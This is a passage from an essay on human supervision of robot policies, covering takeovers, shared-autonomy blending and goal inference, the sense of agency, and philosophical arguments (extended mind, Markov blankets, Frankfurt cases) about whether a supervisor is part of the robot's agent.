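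Real supervisors also react to what has happened over time. *Q-OIL* (2026) found that stalled or reversed progress over the preceding steps distinguished human takeovers from other moments. The policy's current action was about as good, relative to the best one, when people intervened as when they did not. A model could allow for this by including recent history in the state, but a supervisor who gradually comes to trust the robot would be harder to model. If the share of rescued pushes fell from 90% to 30%, the value of proposing a push would drop from 9.2 to 4.4, although nothing about the peg had changed.

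Supervisors may also see things that the policy cannot. Suppose the peg leans left in 60% of attempts and right in 40%, but the policy's small images do not show which. The supervisor can see the lean and always guides the peg the opposite way, earning a reward of 10. Values estimated from a log of executed actions would then be 10 for both "guide left" and "guide right". If a wrong guess earned nothing, the best the policy could do alone would be to always guide right, earning 6 on average. Crediting the executed action can therefore hide how much a success depended on the supervisor.

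### Does the log show where the agent ends?

Replacing "guide" with "push" in the log changes the training data and can produce a different policy. By contrast, Jiang observed that many learning algorithms behave the same wherever an analyst draws the boundary between agent and environment, as long as the way they estimate values stays fixed.

Choosing which action to train on does not change what happened in the recorded episode. If a log like I3L's also included rewards, an engineer could use it to train one policy on the executed actions and another on the proposed ones. If the training record determined what counted as part of the agent, the same episode would have involved two different agents. Crediting the agent with both actions works as a training method, but it makes no sense as an account of what the agent is, because it would put the supervisor both inside the agent and in its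 environment.

Whether to count an override as the robot's action or as part of its world is a choice of frame, in the sense that Abel and colleagues describe. Engineers can have good reasons to record it one way rather than the other, but those reasons concern how the robot will perform after training.

We can learn little about the supervisor from these values. Guiding has a value of 10 in the first log no matter who does it, and the log doesn't record what the supervisor saw or wanted. Pushing would still have a value of 9.2 in the second log if a spring, rather than a person, guided the peg in after 90% of pushes. A policy can therefore learn to rely on rescue without having the goal of being rescued or representing the supervisor at all.

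The record does affect how much the finished policy depends on the supervisor, which engineers can measure by testing the policy with and without one. The policy that learned to push scores 9.2 with a supervisor and 2 without one, so most of its success depends on the supervisor. But dependence alone does not make the supervisor part of the agent, just as sugar is not part of the bacterium that feeds on it.

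## Shared autonomy: one command from two sources

During a takeover, each command comes from either the supervisor or the policy. In shared autonomy, the robot can also carry out a mixture that neither of them proposed. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, described such mixtures with a single formula, which they called *policy blending*:

command = *α* × machine + (1 − *α*) × human

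The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and engineers call the choice of its value *arbitration*. When *α* is 0.25, an operator's command to move an arm 8 mm to the left and the machine's command to move it 4 mm to the left combine to move it 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 8 = 7 mm to the left. The operator has full control when *α* is 0 and the machine has it when *α* is 1, so a takeover is a drop in *α* from 1 to 0. The machine's command can come from a learned policy or from a planning program that engineers wrote.

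### Inferring the person's goal

The machine needs a destination before it can produce a useful command. In Dragan and Srinivasa's system, the software knows which objects are within reach but not which one the operator wants. One simple rule is to pick the object closest to where the operator has steered. A better rule also uses the starting point. For each object, the software works out how much of a detour the operator has made if that object is the goal:

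detour = distance travelled + shortest distance left − shortest distance from the start

The probability of a goal falls exponentially as the detour grows. Suppose the operator has moved a peg 10 cm. Socket A was 9 cm away at the start and is now 6 cm away, while socket B was 21 cm away and is now 12 cm away. The first rule picks A because it is closer. But the detour is 10 + 6 − 9 = 7 cm for A and 10 + 12 − 21 = 1 cm for B. If the sockets were equally likely at first and each centimetre of detour lowers a goal's log-likelihood by 0.5, B is now about 20 (*e*³) times as likely as A, which gives it a probability of 95%.

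Dragan and Srinivasa compared the two rules on recordings of eight people reaching for the farther of two objects. They found that the second rule identified the right object for much more of the movement, even after they allowed for the first rule's disadvantage with distant objects. Path length is still a crude guide to the intended object, because some people moved the arm one joint at a time.

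Newer systems draw on more than hand movements. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) adds an eye tracker. The software estimates the probability that each object is the operator's target, and raises it when the operator steers towards that object or looks at it. It ignores the rapid eye movements between fixed gazes.

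### Setting the weight

Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that *α* should depend on the software's confidence in its prediction. One measure of confidence is 1 − *d*/*D*, where *d* is the distance to the predicted object and *D* is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. They tested two settings. The "timid" setting raised *α* as confidence increased but never gave the machine full control, while the "aggressive" setting gave it full control as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

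All eight users finished faster with the aggressive setting when the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach, but the timid setting was significantly faster when the prediction was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa estimated that the aggressive setting would save time overall only if the machine was wrong in fewer than 16% of cases.

Genua and colleagues use *entropy*, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the possible goals. If *b*(*g*) is the probability of goal *g* and there are *n* goals, the normalised entropy is

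*Ĥ* = −Σ *b*(*g*) log *b*(*g*) / log *n*

It is 1 when all goals are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The software then looks for the position that minimises

*Ĥ* × (distance from the operator's commanded position)² + (1 − *Ĥ*) × Σ *b*(*g*) × (distance from goal *g*)²

Without speed limits or obstacles, the solution is the same blending formula. The human term is the operator's commanded position, the machine term is the probability-weighted average of the goal positions, and *α* is 1 − *Ĥ*.

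This can give the machine a high weight even when two goals are tied. If a bin holds six objects and the software has narrowed the choice to two, each with a probability of 50%, *Ĥ* is log 2 / log 6, or 0.39. The machine then has a weight of 0.61 and pulls the arm towards the point midway between the two objects, although it has not determined which one the operator wants. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) instead used reinforcement learning to train an arbitration rule that gives the person more authority at such decision points.

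In Genua and colleagues' experiment, 20 people used a gamepad to pick objects from a bin in a fixed order. Ties between targets may not have lasted long enough to matter, since the software reached 90% confidence in a target after 2.6 seconds on average. Each pick took 4.4 seconds with this software, 11.2 seconds with a method that took over close to a target it knew in advance, and 24.7 seconds with one that weighted every object by its distance. Operators also moved the joysticks at least 60% less than with either alternative. Genua and colleagues did not test unassisted teleoperation.

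### Steering a pretrained policy

SAPS, the system in which Zhou and colleagues combined gamepad commands with a vision-language-action model, does not infer the operator's goal. The policy has full control whenever the gamepad is idle. While the person is steering, one of three rules sets *α*:

- **Takeover:** *α* is 0.
- **Equal blending:** *α* is 0.5.
- **Agreement:** *α* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−6 cos *θ*)), where *θ* is the angle between the two commands. This gives the policy a weight of 0.998 when the commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles and 0.002 when they are opposed.

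The software does not blend gripper commands. On the real robot, once the person opens or closes the gripper, the policy cannot reverse that action for five seconds.

Fourteen people tried the system in simulation, and 13 used a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They watched through a webcam and had 50 seconds per attempt on the real arm. The last column gives their workload ratings, on which lower is better:

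| Control | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Workload on the real arm (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 38.5 |
| Agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three combinations did much better than the person or the policy alone. In simulation, equal blending did no better than the person alone. Zhou and colleagues point out that one of the simulated tasks required people to steer against the policy for long stretches, which is difficult when the policy's command always has half the weight.

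The policy helped an expert operator in a different way, by making successful attempts faster. On ten modified simulation tasks, SAPS cut the expert's average time for a successful attempt from 46 seconds to between 11 and 13. The expert succeeded in 92.6% to 97.4% of attempts with SAPS, compared with 98.8% by hand and 15.0% for the policy alone.

### How two safe commands can cause a collision

Suppose an obstacle stands directly ahead of a moving robot. The person steers left, which counts as +1, and the machine steers right, which counts as −1. Either command alone would take the robot safely past. With *α* = 0.5, the sideways command is

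0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) = 0

and the robot drives straight into the obstacle.

In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, Trautman (2016) traces such failures to blending's assumption that the person and the machine each have only one possible future. In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, Trautman (2015) had already proved that blending is not, in general, the best way to achieve agreement, safety and efficiency together.

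Changing the weight can prevent the collision, but the right weight depends on the scene. In *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation*, Maeda (2022) simulated an operator who steered away from an obstacle while the machine followed a path that led into it. The highest *α* that avoided a collision was 0.1 in one scene and 0.6 in another that differed only in the obstacle's position.

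The agreement rule in SAPS gives the person nearly all the weight when the commands are opposed, but it does not prevent the collision in the example because both commands also include forward motion. Written as forward and sideways speeds, they are (1, +1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, so the rule sets *α* to 0.5. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their blending rules can cause collisions when the person and the policy choose different sides. With the agreement rule, the operator can avoid the collision by steering directly against the policy, back the way the robot came.

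Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a person can always get a blended robot out of a standstill, except when the machine has all the weight and never moves, or when it opposes every command the person gives with exactly the weight that cancels it. If the machine's command is −*k* times the person's, the machine's cancelling weight is 1/(*k* + 1), or 0.5 when the two commands are equally strong. The theorem does not apply here because the robot is not at a standstill.

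A safeguard that discards human commands it classifies as dangerous can backfire, as in a case Trautman describes. A robot has to reach a service lift behind a crowd waiting for another lift. The operator hears the crowd's lift arriving, realises the crowd is about to clear and steers straight ahead. The safeguard discards the command, and the robot swerves towards the wall and gets caught at the edge of the crowd.

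Trautman's alternative keeps several possible routes for both the operator and the machine and chooses the most probable combination. Suppose the machine assigns 55% to the right and 45% to the left, while the operator's commands suggest a 90% chance that the operator wants to go left. If both must choose the same side, left scores 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 and right scores 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055, so the robot goes left. Trautman's scenarios are thought experiments, so they do not show how often blending fails in practice.

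### Feeding the human command into the machine's decision

*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) compares two ways of connecting a person and the software that helps control a robot. Blending combines their commands in parallel. *Policy shaping* puts them in series, so the person's command is an input to the software's decision and only the software's command reaches the robot. The paper describes the human and the software as two agents operating one robot, which leaves open whether the two together could also count as one agent.

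One example of policy shaping is a method by Javdani and colleagues, which treats the operator's goal as a part of the situation that the machine can't observe directly. The machine chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each goal. Suppose the operator may want either of two cups, one on the left and one on the right, and cost is the number of steps left to reach the wanted cup. Moving forward leaves six steps to either cup. Moving left leaves five steps to the left cup but nine to the right one. If both cups are equally likely, moving left leaves an average of seven steps, so the machine moves forward. It moves left only when the probability of the left cup exceeds 75%.

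The machine can therefore help before it has identified the person's goal, whereas many blending systems wait until one goal is clearly the most likely. Yousefi and colleagues write that policy shaping performs better in some situations, but that it takes more computation and users report being less comfortable with it.

### Why the weight does not measure authorship

Under policy shaping, the machine issues every command, as if *α* were always 1. The person can still decide where the robot goes, because the machine's command depends on the person's input.

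The same thing happens in blending when the machine infers the person's goal. Suppose *α* is 0.8 and the machine's command moves by 0.5 for each unit of human input. The person's total influence is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6

The first term is the direct effect of the person's command, and the second is its effect through the machine. Changing the person's command by one unit changes the robot's command by 0.6, but using *α* to measure authorship would credit the person with only 20% of the movement.

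This calculation assumes that *α* stays fixed, but in SAPS it changes as soon as the person touches the stick. Suppose the policy commands a speed of 1 with *α* = 1, and the person then gives a forward nudge of 0.01. Under equal blending, *α* falls to 0.5 and the command becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. The nudge contributes only 0.005 to the command but roughly halves the robot's speed. Operators can also influence the robot without giving any command. In Genua and colleagues' system, looking at a different object is enough to shift the robot's target.

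The machine's behaviour also influences the person's commands. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, list this closed loop between the machine's prediction and the user's behaviour among the challenges for shared control. When the robot in their earlier study headed for the wrong object, people pushed the other way, which lowered the software's confidence and made the robot follow them. Their commands were partly a response to the machine's mistake. A log of both commands and *α* at every step would show what went into each mixture, but not what the person would have done if the machine had behaved differently.

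### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists use the term *sense of agency* for the feeling of controlling one's actions and their consequences. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of human autonomy and agency around robots, seven of which measured this feeling. In some, participants rated how much control they felt. Five measured the feeling indirectly through *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive the interval between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it is. In a typical task, participants press a key, hear a tone and estimate the time between the two. A shorter estimate suggests a stronger sense of agency.

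In two of the experiments, one measuring this with intentional binding and the other with ratings, people had a weaker sense of agency when they did a task with a robot than when they did it alone. In another, it was weaker when a robot looked away than when it made eye contact. Glawe and colleagues found no clear overall trend. They also left out robots that need a human operator, so their review does not cover shared control.

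In two experiments from 2026, researchers asked operators directly about shared control, but collected only ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, Genua and colleagues' participants rated their control at 5.65 when the machine's average weight was 0.68, and at 5.80 with the method that took over near a known target, which gave the machine an average weight of 0.23. The difference was not statistically significant. They rated their control at only 3.10 with the method that weighted every object by its distance. Participants often found this method's behaviour abrupt, and it could pull the arm towards the wrong object. Participants' sense of control may have depended more on whether the robot went where they wanted than on their share of the command.

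*Affective Shared Autonomy* reports that people felt more in control, on average, when software sometimes took over one of the two robot arms they were steering. The 30 participants steered the arms by moving a pair of matching handles. One group worked without assistance. In the second group, assistance began when spatial conditions in the task called for it, and in the third, when software detected signs of frustration, stress, fatigue or sadness. During assistance, the software suspended the operator's commands to one arm and moved both that arm and its handle along a planned path. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average ratings for overall control were 5.80 without assistance, 6.50 with the spatial trigger and 7.40 with the emotional one.

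These ratings are weak evidence that assistance increases the sense of agency. Each group had only ten people, each person tried only one condition, and the paper reports no statistical test of the differences. Ratings of how well the robot responded to direct steering were similar in all three groups. Ratings of mastery of the task rose from 6.10 without assistance to 8.40 with the emotional trigger, so people may have been reporting their success at the task when they rated their control.

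Whether someone is in control depends on what the robot would do if they acted differently. In Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 study, some users of the aggressive mode did not realise that they were following the robot's movements rather than steering it. They felt in control because it was going where they intended. They still had some control, because pushing the other way would have lowered the software's confidence and made the robot follow them. An operator has less control when the software has suspended their commands, because moving the handle no longer steers the arm, though an explicit stop still ends the assistance.

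Feeling in control can also matter more to people than performance. The SAPS user with quadriplegia completed tasks on the real arm 15.5% faster with shared control than with teleoperation, and succeeded equally often, but still preferred teleoperation. The user also reported a lower workload with it (27.5, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the three shared modes). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the user's unusually long experience of steering robots may explain the preference.

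### The machine's goal in assistance

Suppose the machine infers that the operator wants the red cup and starts moving towards it. The machine is better described as moving towards whichever cup the operator seems to want than as having the goal of reaching the red cup. Both descriptions correctly predict the next few centimetres, but only the first predicts that the machine will change direction too if the operator then steers towards the blue cup.

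A goal that depends on someone else's wishes can still be a goal. A taxi driver heading for the station will turn round if the passenger asks for the airport, but until then the driver is trying to reach the station as a means of taking the passenger where they want to go. If the machine has the goal of assisting, it may have the goal of reaching the red cup in the same way. If it doesn't have the goal of assisting, its change of direction shows only that its target depends on its input.

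Maeda's software computes a path to every object and follows the path to the one the robot's hand is pointing at most directly. In a study with 11 people, the target changed partway through the task, and the software switched paths once the operator had turned the robot. It would have done the same if somebody had turned the robot by bumping into it. The software has no representation of the person or of what they want, so it is an exaggeration to say that it aims to assist.

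Javdani and colleagues' method is a better candidate, because the quantity it minimises depends on the person's goal. Moving forward between two cups makes sense as a way of helping someone whose choice is still unclear, but not for a machine whose own goal is to reach one of the cups. Models called assistance games go further and make the person's unknown reward the machine's own objective. In both cases, however, engineers chose the objective. On the enactive standard, it is the machine's own norm only if success or failure matters to the machine.

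SAPS is the hardest to describe as having a goal of assisting. Its policy doesn't receive the gamepad input, so it would produce the same command from the same images and instruction if nobody were there. The person's input affects the policy only by changing the scene and the arm. When the person and the policy work well together, it is because the person steers the robot into situations the policy can handle.

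## Is the human part of the agent?

An operator who shares control of a robot arm with a learned policy keeps adjusting to the policy, and the policy responds to the results of the operator's actions. Two things that continually affect each other in this way form a *coupled system*. They could be separate things that control the same arm, or parts of one larger agent. "The Extended Mind" gives the best-known argument for counting them as one, using examples of a video game and a notebook.

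### The parity argument

In the game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape 90 degrees mentally, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or on the screen with a button, which takes about 300. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to line it up. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue that if rotating a shape with the implant is part of the player's thinking, so is rotating it with the button, because the only difference is that the button is outside the head. Philosophers call the rule behind this argument the *parity principle*: a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count as thinking outside it.

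Their other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down anything worth remembering in a notebook. On the way to a museum, Otto looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before opening the notebook, just as Inga did before thinking about it. They point to four features of the case:

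- Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant.
- The information is easy to get at.
- Otto accepts the information automatically on finding it.
- Otto consciously accepted it at some point in the past.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They also allow that another person could serve the same role as the notebook, given a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. One partner in a very close couple might serve this role, or a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals.

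The parity principle seems to apply to the supervisor who freed the stuck peg. If a program inside the robot had freed the peg in the same way, engineers would count the program as part of the robot's control system. But the supervisor, unlike the program, has other goals, can refuse to help and will go home at the end of the shift. The parity principle gives us a reason to ignore the supervisor's location, but not to ignore these differences.

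### Who becomes part of whom

A person and a robot could become one agent in two ways. The robot could become part of the person, as a cane might become part of someone who walks with it, which is called *tool incorporation*. Or the person could become part of the robot's agent, which we can call *human inclusion*. Both cases involve the same bodies and cables, so it is easy to mistake one claim for the other.

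Tool incorporation and human inclusion differ in which agent remains when the connection between human and robot fails. If the robot was a tool incorporated into the operator, the operator remains and has lost one part, like someone who has dropped a cane. If the human was included in the robot's agent, that agent continues without the human who noticed its mistakes.

Clark and Chalmers start with Otto, who already thought and acted before he bought his notebook. Tool incorporation also starts with an existing agent, because the operator is an agent by any definition. Human inclusion requires the robot either to be an agent already or to become one when the human joins. If the frozen peg policy is not an agent, the supervisor has no agent to extend, and the supervisor's contribution has to make a new agent out of the pair.

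### Robots as parts of their operators

People who use a cane for long enough tend to stop noticing it and to feel the pavement at its tip, and people who operate robots can have a similar experience. Takayama (2011), in *Perspectives on agency*, distinguishes how things seem in the moment from how they seem on reflection. During an operation, an expert surgeon may experience a remotely controlled robot as part of their own body, while believing on reflection that it is just another machine in the hospital.

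Such feelings are poor evidence of whether one thing is part of another. Takayama also gives the examples of a foot that has gone to sleep, which can feel like an object hanging off the leg, and expert ballroom dancers, who can feel like a single entity while they dance. The foot is still part of the person, and the dancers are still two people. Takayama is interested in how people perceive agency and leaves open what actually has it.

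The conditions that Otto's notebook meets provide a better test. Suppose a person with quadriplegia lives with a robot arm that is always charged and within reach, and uses it for most tasks without checking each movement. The arm then meets the conditions about as well as the notebook does. If a paid operator uses a pair of robot arms to pour coffee all day, those arms meet the conditions only while the operator is at work. Clark and Chalmers accept that the conditions might hold only in a specific domain, so this limit need not rule out the operator's case.

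A learned policy under supervision fails the test because supervisors have to question what the policy does and be ready to reject it, whereas Otto accepts the notebook's entries without question. Supervisors who came to trust the policy as Otto trusts the notebook would no longer be supervising.

Research on artificial limbs suggests a further difficulty with robots that learn. Mathewson, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative capital*, propose treating a robotic arm prosthesis as a second agent. They define agency as the degree to which a system can have, seek and achieve goals, and list five attributes that can contribute to it:

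1. responding to signals in a fixed way
2. adapting over time
3. pursuing a goal
4. treating the partner as something that adapts
5. treating the partner as something that pursues a goal

A prosthesis that converts muscle signals into movement by a fixed rule has only the first attribute, and is the most like a cane. More advanced prostheses learn which patterns of muscle activity go with which movements, while the wearer learns to produce clearer patterns. Mathewson and colleagues call what the wearer and prosthesis build up "communicative capital", and compare the pair to a person with a guide dog, which is not part of its owner however well they work together.

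This proposal for designing prostheses suggests that a cleverer robot may be harder to incorporate, though it does not prove that an agent cannot be part of another agent. When a device pursues goals, its users have to allow for what it may do next, and cannot stop noticing it as easily as they could a cane. The home user of SAPS preferred steering the arm alone to sharing control, which would be consistent with this, although one person's preference is slim evidence.

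### Being connected and being a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa mock the extended mind by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answering that it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of a *coupling-constitution fallacy*, which is concluding that something is part of a thinker because it is closely connected to one. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle, but they are not part of it.

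Clark (2006) maintains that this does not undermine the argument, and Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind. One good reply is that the pencil does not have to think to be part of a system that thinks, just as a single brain cell does not. Another is that the argument about Otto depends on the job the notebook does, and its connection to Otto matters only because it could not do that job otherwise. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to explain why doing the same job as a memory is not enough.

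Adams and Aizawa hold that thinking requires states whose meaning, unlike a stop sign's, does not come from social convention. They also claim that brains process information differently from tools, so that, as a matter of fact, thinking takes place only in brains. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They say that brains can handle language, recognise faces and drive cars while consumer electronics cannot, but machines now do all three. Machines may still do these things differently from brains, but these examples no longer show that.

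For the supervised robot, the objection is stronger against counting the human as part of the agent than against counting a tool as part of it. A brain cell's contribution makes sense only as part of something larger, but the supervisor is already a complete agent without the robot, one who notices that the peg is off-centre, wants it in the socket and decides to lift it. In the joke, the supervisor would be the mathematician and the robot would be the pencil. Connecting them does not give the robot the supervisor's knowledge of where the peg is.

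Even if the objection is right, some connected things can be parts of the same whole, as the heart and lungs are parts of one animal. Distinguishing these from cases like the nerve and the muscle requires a criterion other than connection, and some researchers have looked for a statistical one.

### Can Markov blankets settle the boundary?

The *Markov blanket* of a variable in a statistical model is the smallest set of other variables whose values, once known, leave nothing more to learn about it from the rest of the model. Researchers working with the *free energy principle*, Karl Friston's mathematical framework for brains and living systems, have used Markov blankets to mark where an organism or a mind ends.

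Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, introduce the idea with a burglar alarm. Movement in the house or a power surge can set it off. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone the owner when they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when there has been no alarm. The blanket of the alarm contains:

- its direct causes, the movement and the power surge
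- its direct effects, the two phone calls
- the other causes of those effects, here John's tinnitus

The burglar is outside the blanket because, once we know there was movement, learning that a burglar caused it tells us nothing more about the alarm. The tinnitus is inside because it is another possible explanation for John's call.

A similar model of shared control shows why this does not settle who belongs to the agent. Suppose the camera image determines the policy's command, the supervisor's judgement determines the supervisor's command, and the robot executes the average of the two. The blanket depends on which variables we choose to put inside:

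| Variables inside | Markov blanket |
|---|---|
| Policy's command | Camera image, executed command, supervisor's command |
| Supervisor's command | Supervisor's judgement, executed command, policy's command |
| Both commands | Camera image, supervisor's judgement, executed command |

The supervisor's command is in the policy's blanket for the same reason as the tinnitus. If the arm moves by the average of the two commands, and it moved 6 mm when the supervisor asked for 8 mm, the policy's command must have been 4 mm. Each row describes a valid blanket, and the mathematics doesn't favour any of them, so we have to decide what is inside the agent before we can calculate its blanket.

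Bruineberg and colleagues make this criticism with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer and a signal from the patient's brain can both activate the nerve cells that move the leg. If we take the brain's signal as the inside, the hammer is part of its blanket, even though the hammer is not part of the patient. The result also depends on how detailed the model is. If we left the supervisor out of the model of shared control and treated their commands as random noise, the policy's blanket would contain only the image and the executed command.

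They therefore distinguish "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, from "Friston blankets". A Pearl blanket is a feature of a model, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. Moving from the first to the second requires further philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics does not provide.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that it is dangerous to treat a modelling tool as a discovery about the world, but think the two uses lie on a continuum instead of being sharply divided. *There is no “inference within a model”*, another commentary, concludes that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether the mind extends beyond the head. Even on the continuum view, someone would have to show that a particular model of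 the robot and its supervisor was close to the realistic end. Blankets can still be used more modestly here, to identify what a log has to include before anyone can work out the policy's command from the arm's movement.

### Five hard cases

Availability, reliance and trust remain the most usable conditions for membership. Real supervision strains them in different ways.

In a mid-episode takeover, the supervisor sends commands for 40 of the 200 steps. Clark and Chalmers do not require a constant connection, since Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower and Inga cannot use her memory while she sleeps. The supervisor is available throughout, and the robot relies on them when it gets stuck. It is less clear that the robot trusts the supervisor. It accepts every command during the takeover, but only because the software gives it no way to refuse, whereas Otto could have doubted his notebook.

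Suppose a second supervisor replaces the first at step 140. If the agent includes a particular person, the agent that lifted the peg is not the one that began inserting it. We could avoid this by including whoever is on duty, but that describes a role, and the desired depth depends on the person filling it. Supervisors may disagree about whether a peg 15 mm into a 20 mm socket is deep enough. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who walks to 51st Street because his notebook has the wrong address. Similarly, a new supervisor could change where the peg ends up without any change to the robot.

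Clark and Chalmers say there might be a problem with counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind if it were often unavailable when it would be useful. A supervisor shared by several robots can be unavailable in this way. Suppose one person supervises ten robots, each robot needs help 20% of the time, independently of the others, and the supervisor chooses at random among those that need it. A robot that needs help then has the supervisor's attention only about 45% of the time. If each robot needs help 2% of the time, this rises to about 91%. Better policies therefore make the supervisor more available to each robot, but they also make each robot rely on the supervisor less. The same person would also be part of ten agents at once. This is odd but not contradictory, since one accountant can keep the figures for ten clients.

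Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and argue that she still has beliefs as long as the information is accessible. By that reasoning, a delayed video link does not by itself exclude a remote supervisor from being part of the agent. But the same supervisor on the same link could be available for one task and not another, depending on how quickly things go wrong. With a delay of half a second in each direction, a correction arrives at least a second after the event that prompted it, or 30 steps at 30 steps a second. The supervisor can still free a peg that is sitting on the rim. If pressing cracks the socket within half a second, the supervisor can prevent it only by anticipating it.

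**A labeller who left months ago** is not part of the agent, even though their labels may explain why the policy has the function it has. Clark and Chalmers distinguish things that drive behaviour now from causes that are "distal and historical". The labeller is a cause of the second kind, because if they changed their mind today about when to lift the peg, the frozen policy would go on producing the same commands.

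### The supervisor who never acts

Now suppose the policy inserts the peg without help while a supervisor watches, ready to take over. This case has the same structure as a famous thought experiment in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969). Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would force the decision, for instance by manipulating Jones's brain. But Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never steps in.

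Frankfurt argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) notes that we seem to appeal to this principle when we make excuses such as "I had no choice". Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt argues that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black there, because Black played no part in what happened.

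The comparison with a robot supports the narrow point that a standby who does nothing does not take an action away from whoever would otherwise have performed it. This doesn't require the robot to be morally responsible for anything. With a frozen policy, we can test whether the standby made a difference. If the supervisor is out of view of the cameras and touches nothing, the policy receives the same inputs as it would with an empty chair, so the supervisor's presence does not weaken whatever claim the robot has to the action. But Jones acted for reasons, and we cannot conclude from the thought experiment that the policy had any.

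The roles are reversed at step 160 of the original episode, when the supervisor and the policy both choose to press down. The supervisor's command moves the arm, and the policy is now the idle standby that would have produced the movement if the supervisor had let go.

*Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (Di Nucci, 2013) explains Frankfurt's 1978 view that a movement is someone's action if it is under their *guidance*. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. The car's movement is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver is ready and able to intervene effectively. A supervisor with a hand near a robot's controls seems to be in the same position.

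In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci argues that the two ideas conflict. If Black did manipulate Jones's brain, Jones would not guide what followed, and the action would be Black's. Treating Jones as the agent would be like blaming the baton instead of the policeman. In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, Alvarez raises the related objection that the idea of causing someone to perform an action they cannot avoid is inconsistent with what it is to act. Both arguments count against calling an override the policy's action, since the supervisor guides the arm's movement.

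In a footnote, Di Nucci adds that on the guidance view Black seems to take part even when idle, so that Jones and Black both act. The silent supervisor would then be a participant too, but this would not exclude the robot, because two parties can both be able to keep a movement on course. *Responsibility and Self Expression* describes a similar standby as a "fail-safe device" and defends the view that moral responsibility requires only guidance control, even when the device has removed every alternative.

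Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive when something stands ready to compensate for interference. Some policies do this and others don't. The peg policy kept pressing on the rim, so in that situation only the supervisor could have kept the task on course. The HIL-SERL policies that grasped an object again after someone forced the gripper open did compensate. But Frankfurt also distinguishes guidance by an agent from guidance by a mechanism that is not the agent, and we can't tell from the regrasping which kind a policy provides.

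The ability to intervene is therefore a reason to say that the supervisor shares control, but it is not enough to make the supervisor part of the agent. A driver guides a car without being part of it. If the ability to intervene were enough, a parent standing by a climbing frame would be part of the child on it, and anyone who could reach the robot's plug would be part of the robot. Requiring the ability to correct the movement, and not merely to stop it, would exclude the person by the plug but not the parent, who can move the child's foot to a safer rung.

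### Always in, sometimes in or never in

There are three simple rules for deciding when a supervisor belongs to the robot's agent. The supervisor could belong throughout the shift, only while in control, or never. They have different consequences:

| Situation | In throughout the shift | In only while in control | Never in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy works while supervisor watches | In | Out | Out |
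| Supervisor frees the peg | In | In | Out |
| New supervisor takes over mid-rescue | One person replaces another | One person replaces another | No change to the agent |
| One supervisor watches ten robots | In ten agents at once | In at most one at a time | Out |
| Labeller left months ago | Out | Out | Out |

Counting the supervisor as part of the agent throughout the shift makes it easy to explain why the robot and supervisor together are so reliable. But it also makes a supervisor who did nothing part of the agent that inserted the peg. And when engineers test the policy alone, they are testing a different agent from the one that worked under supervision, even though the robot and its policy are the same.

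Counting the supervisor as part of the agent only while they are in control fits the log best, but then no single agent does the whole task. The robot alone puts the peg on the rim, the robot and supervisor together free it, and the robot alone pushes it in. The rule also makes the supervisor's membership depend on technical details. On the I3L arm, the half-second delay in handing back control would keep the supervisor in the agent for 15 steps after they let go. In shared autonomy, it is often unclear when someone is in control, because a glance at an object can redirect the arm.

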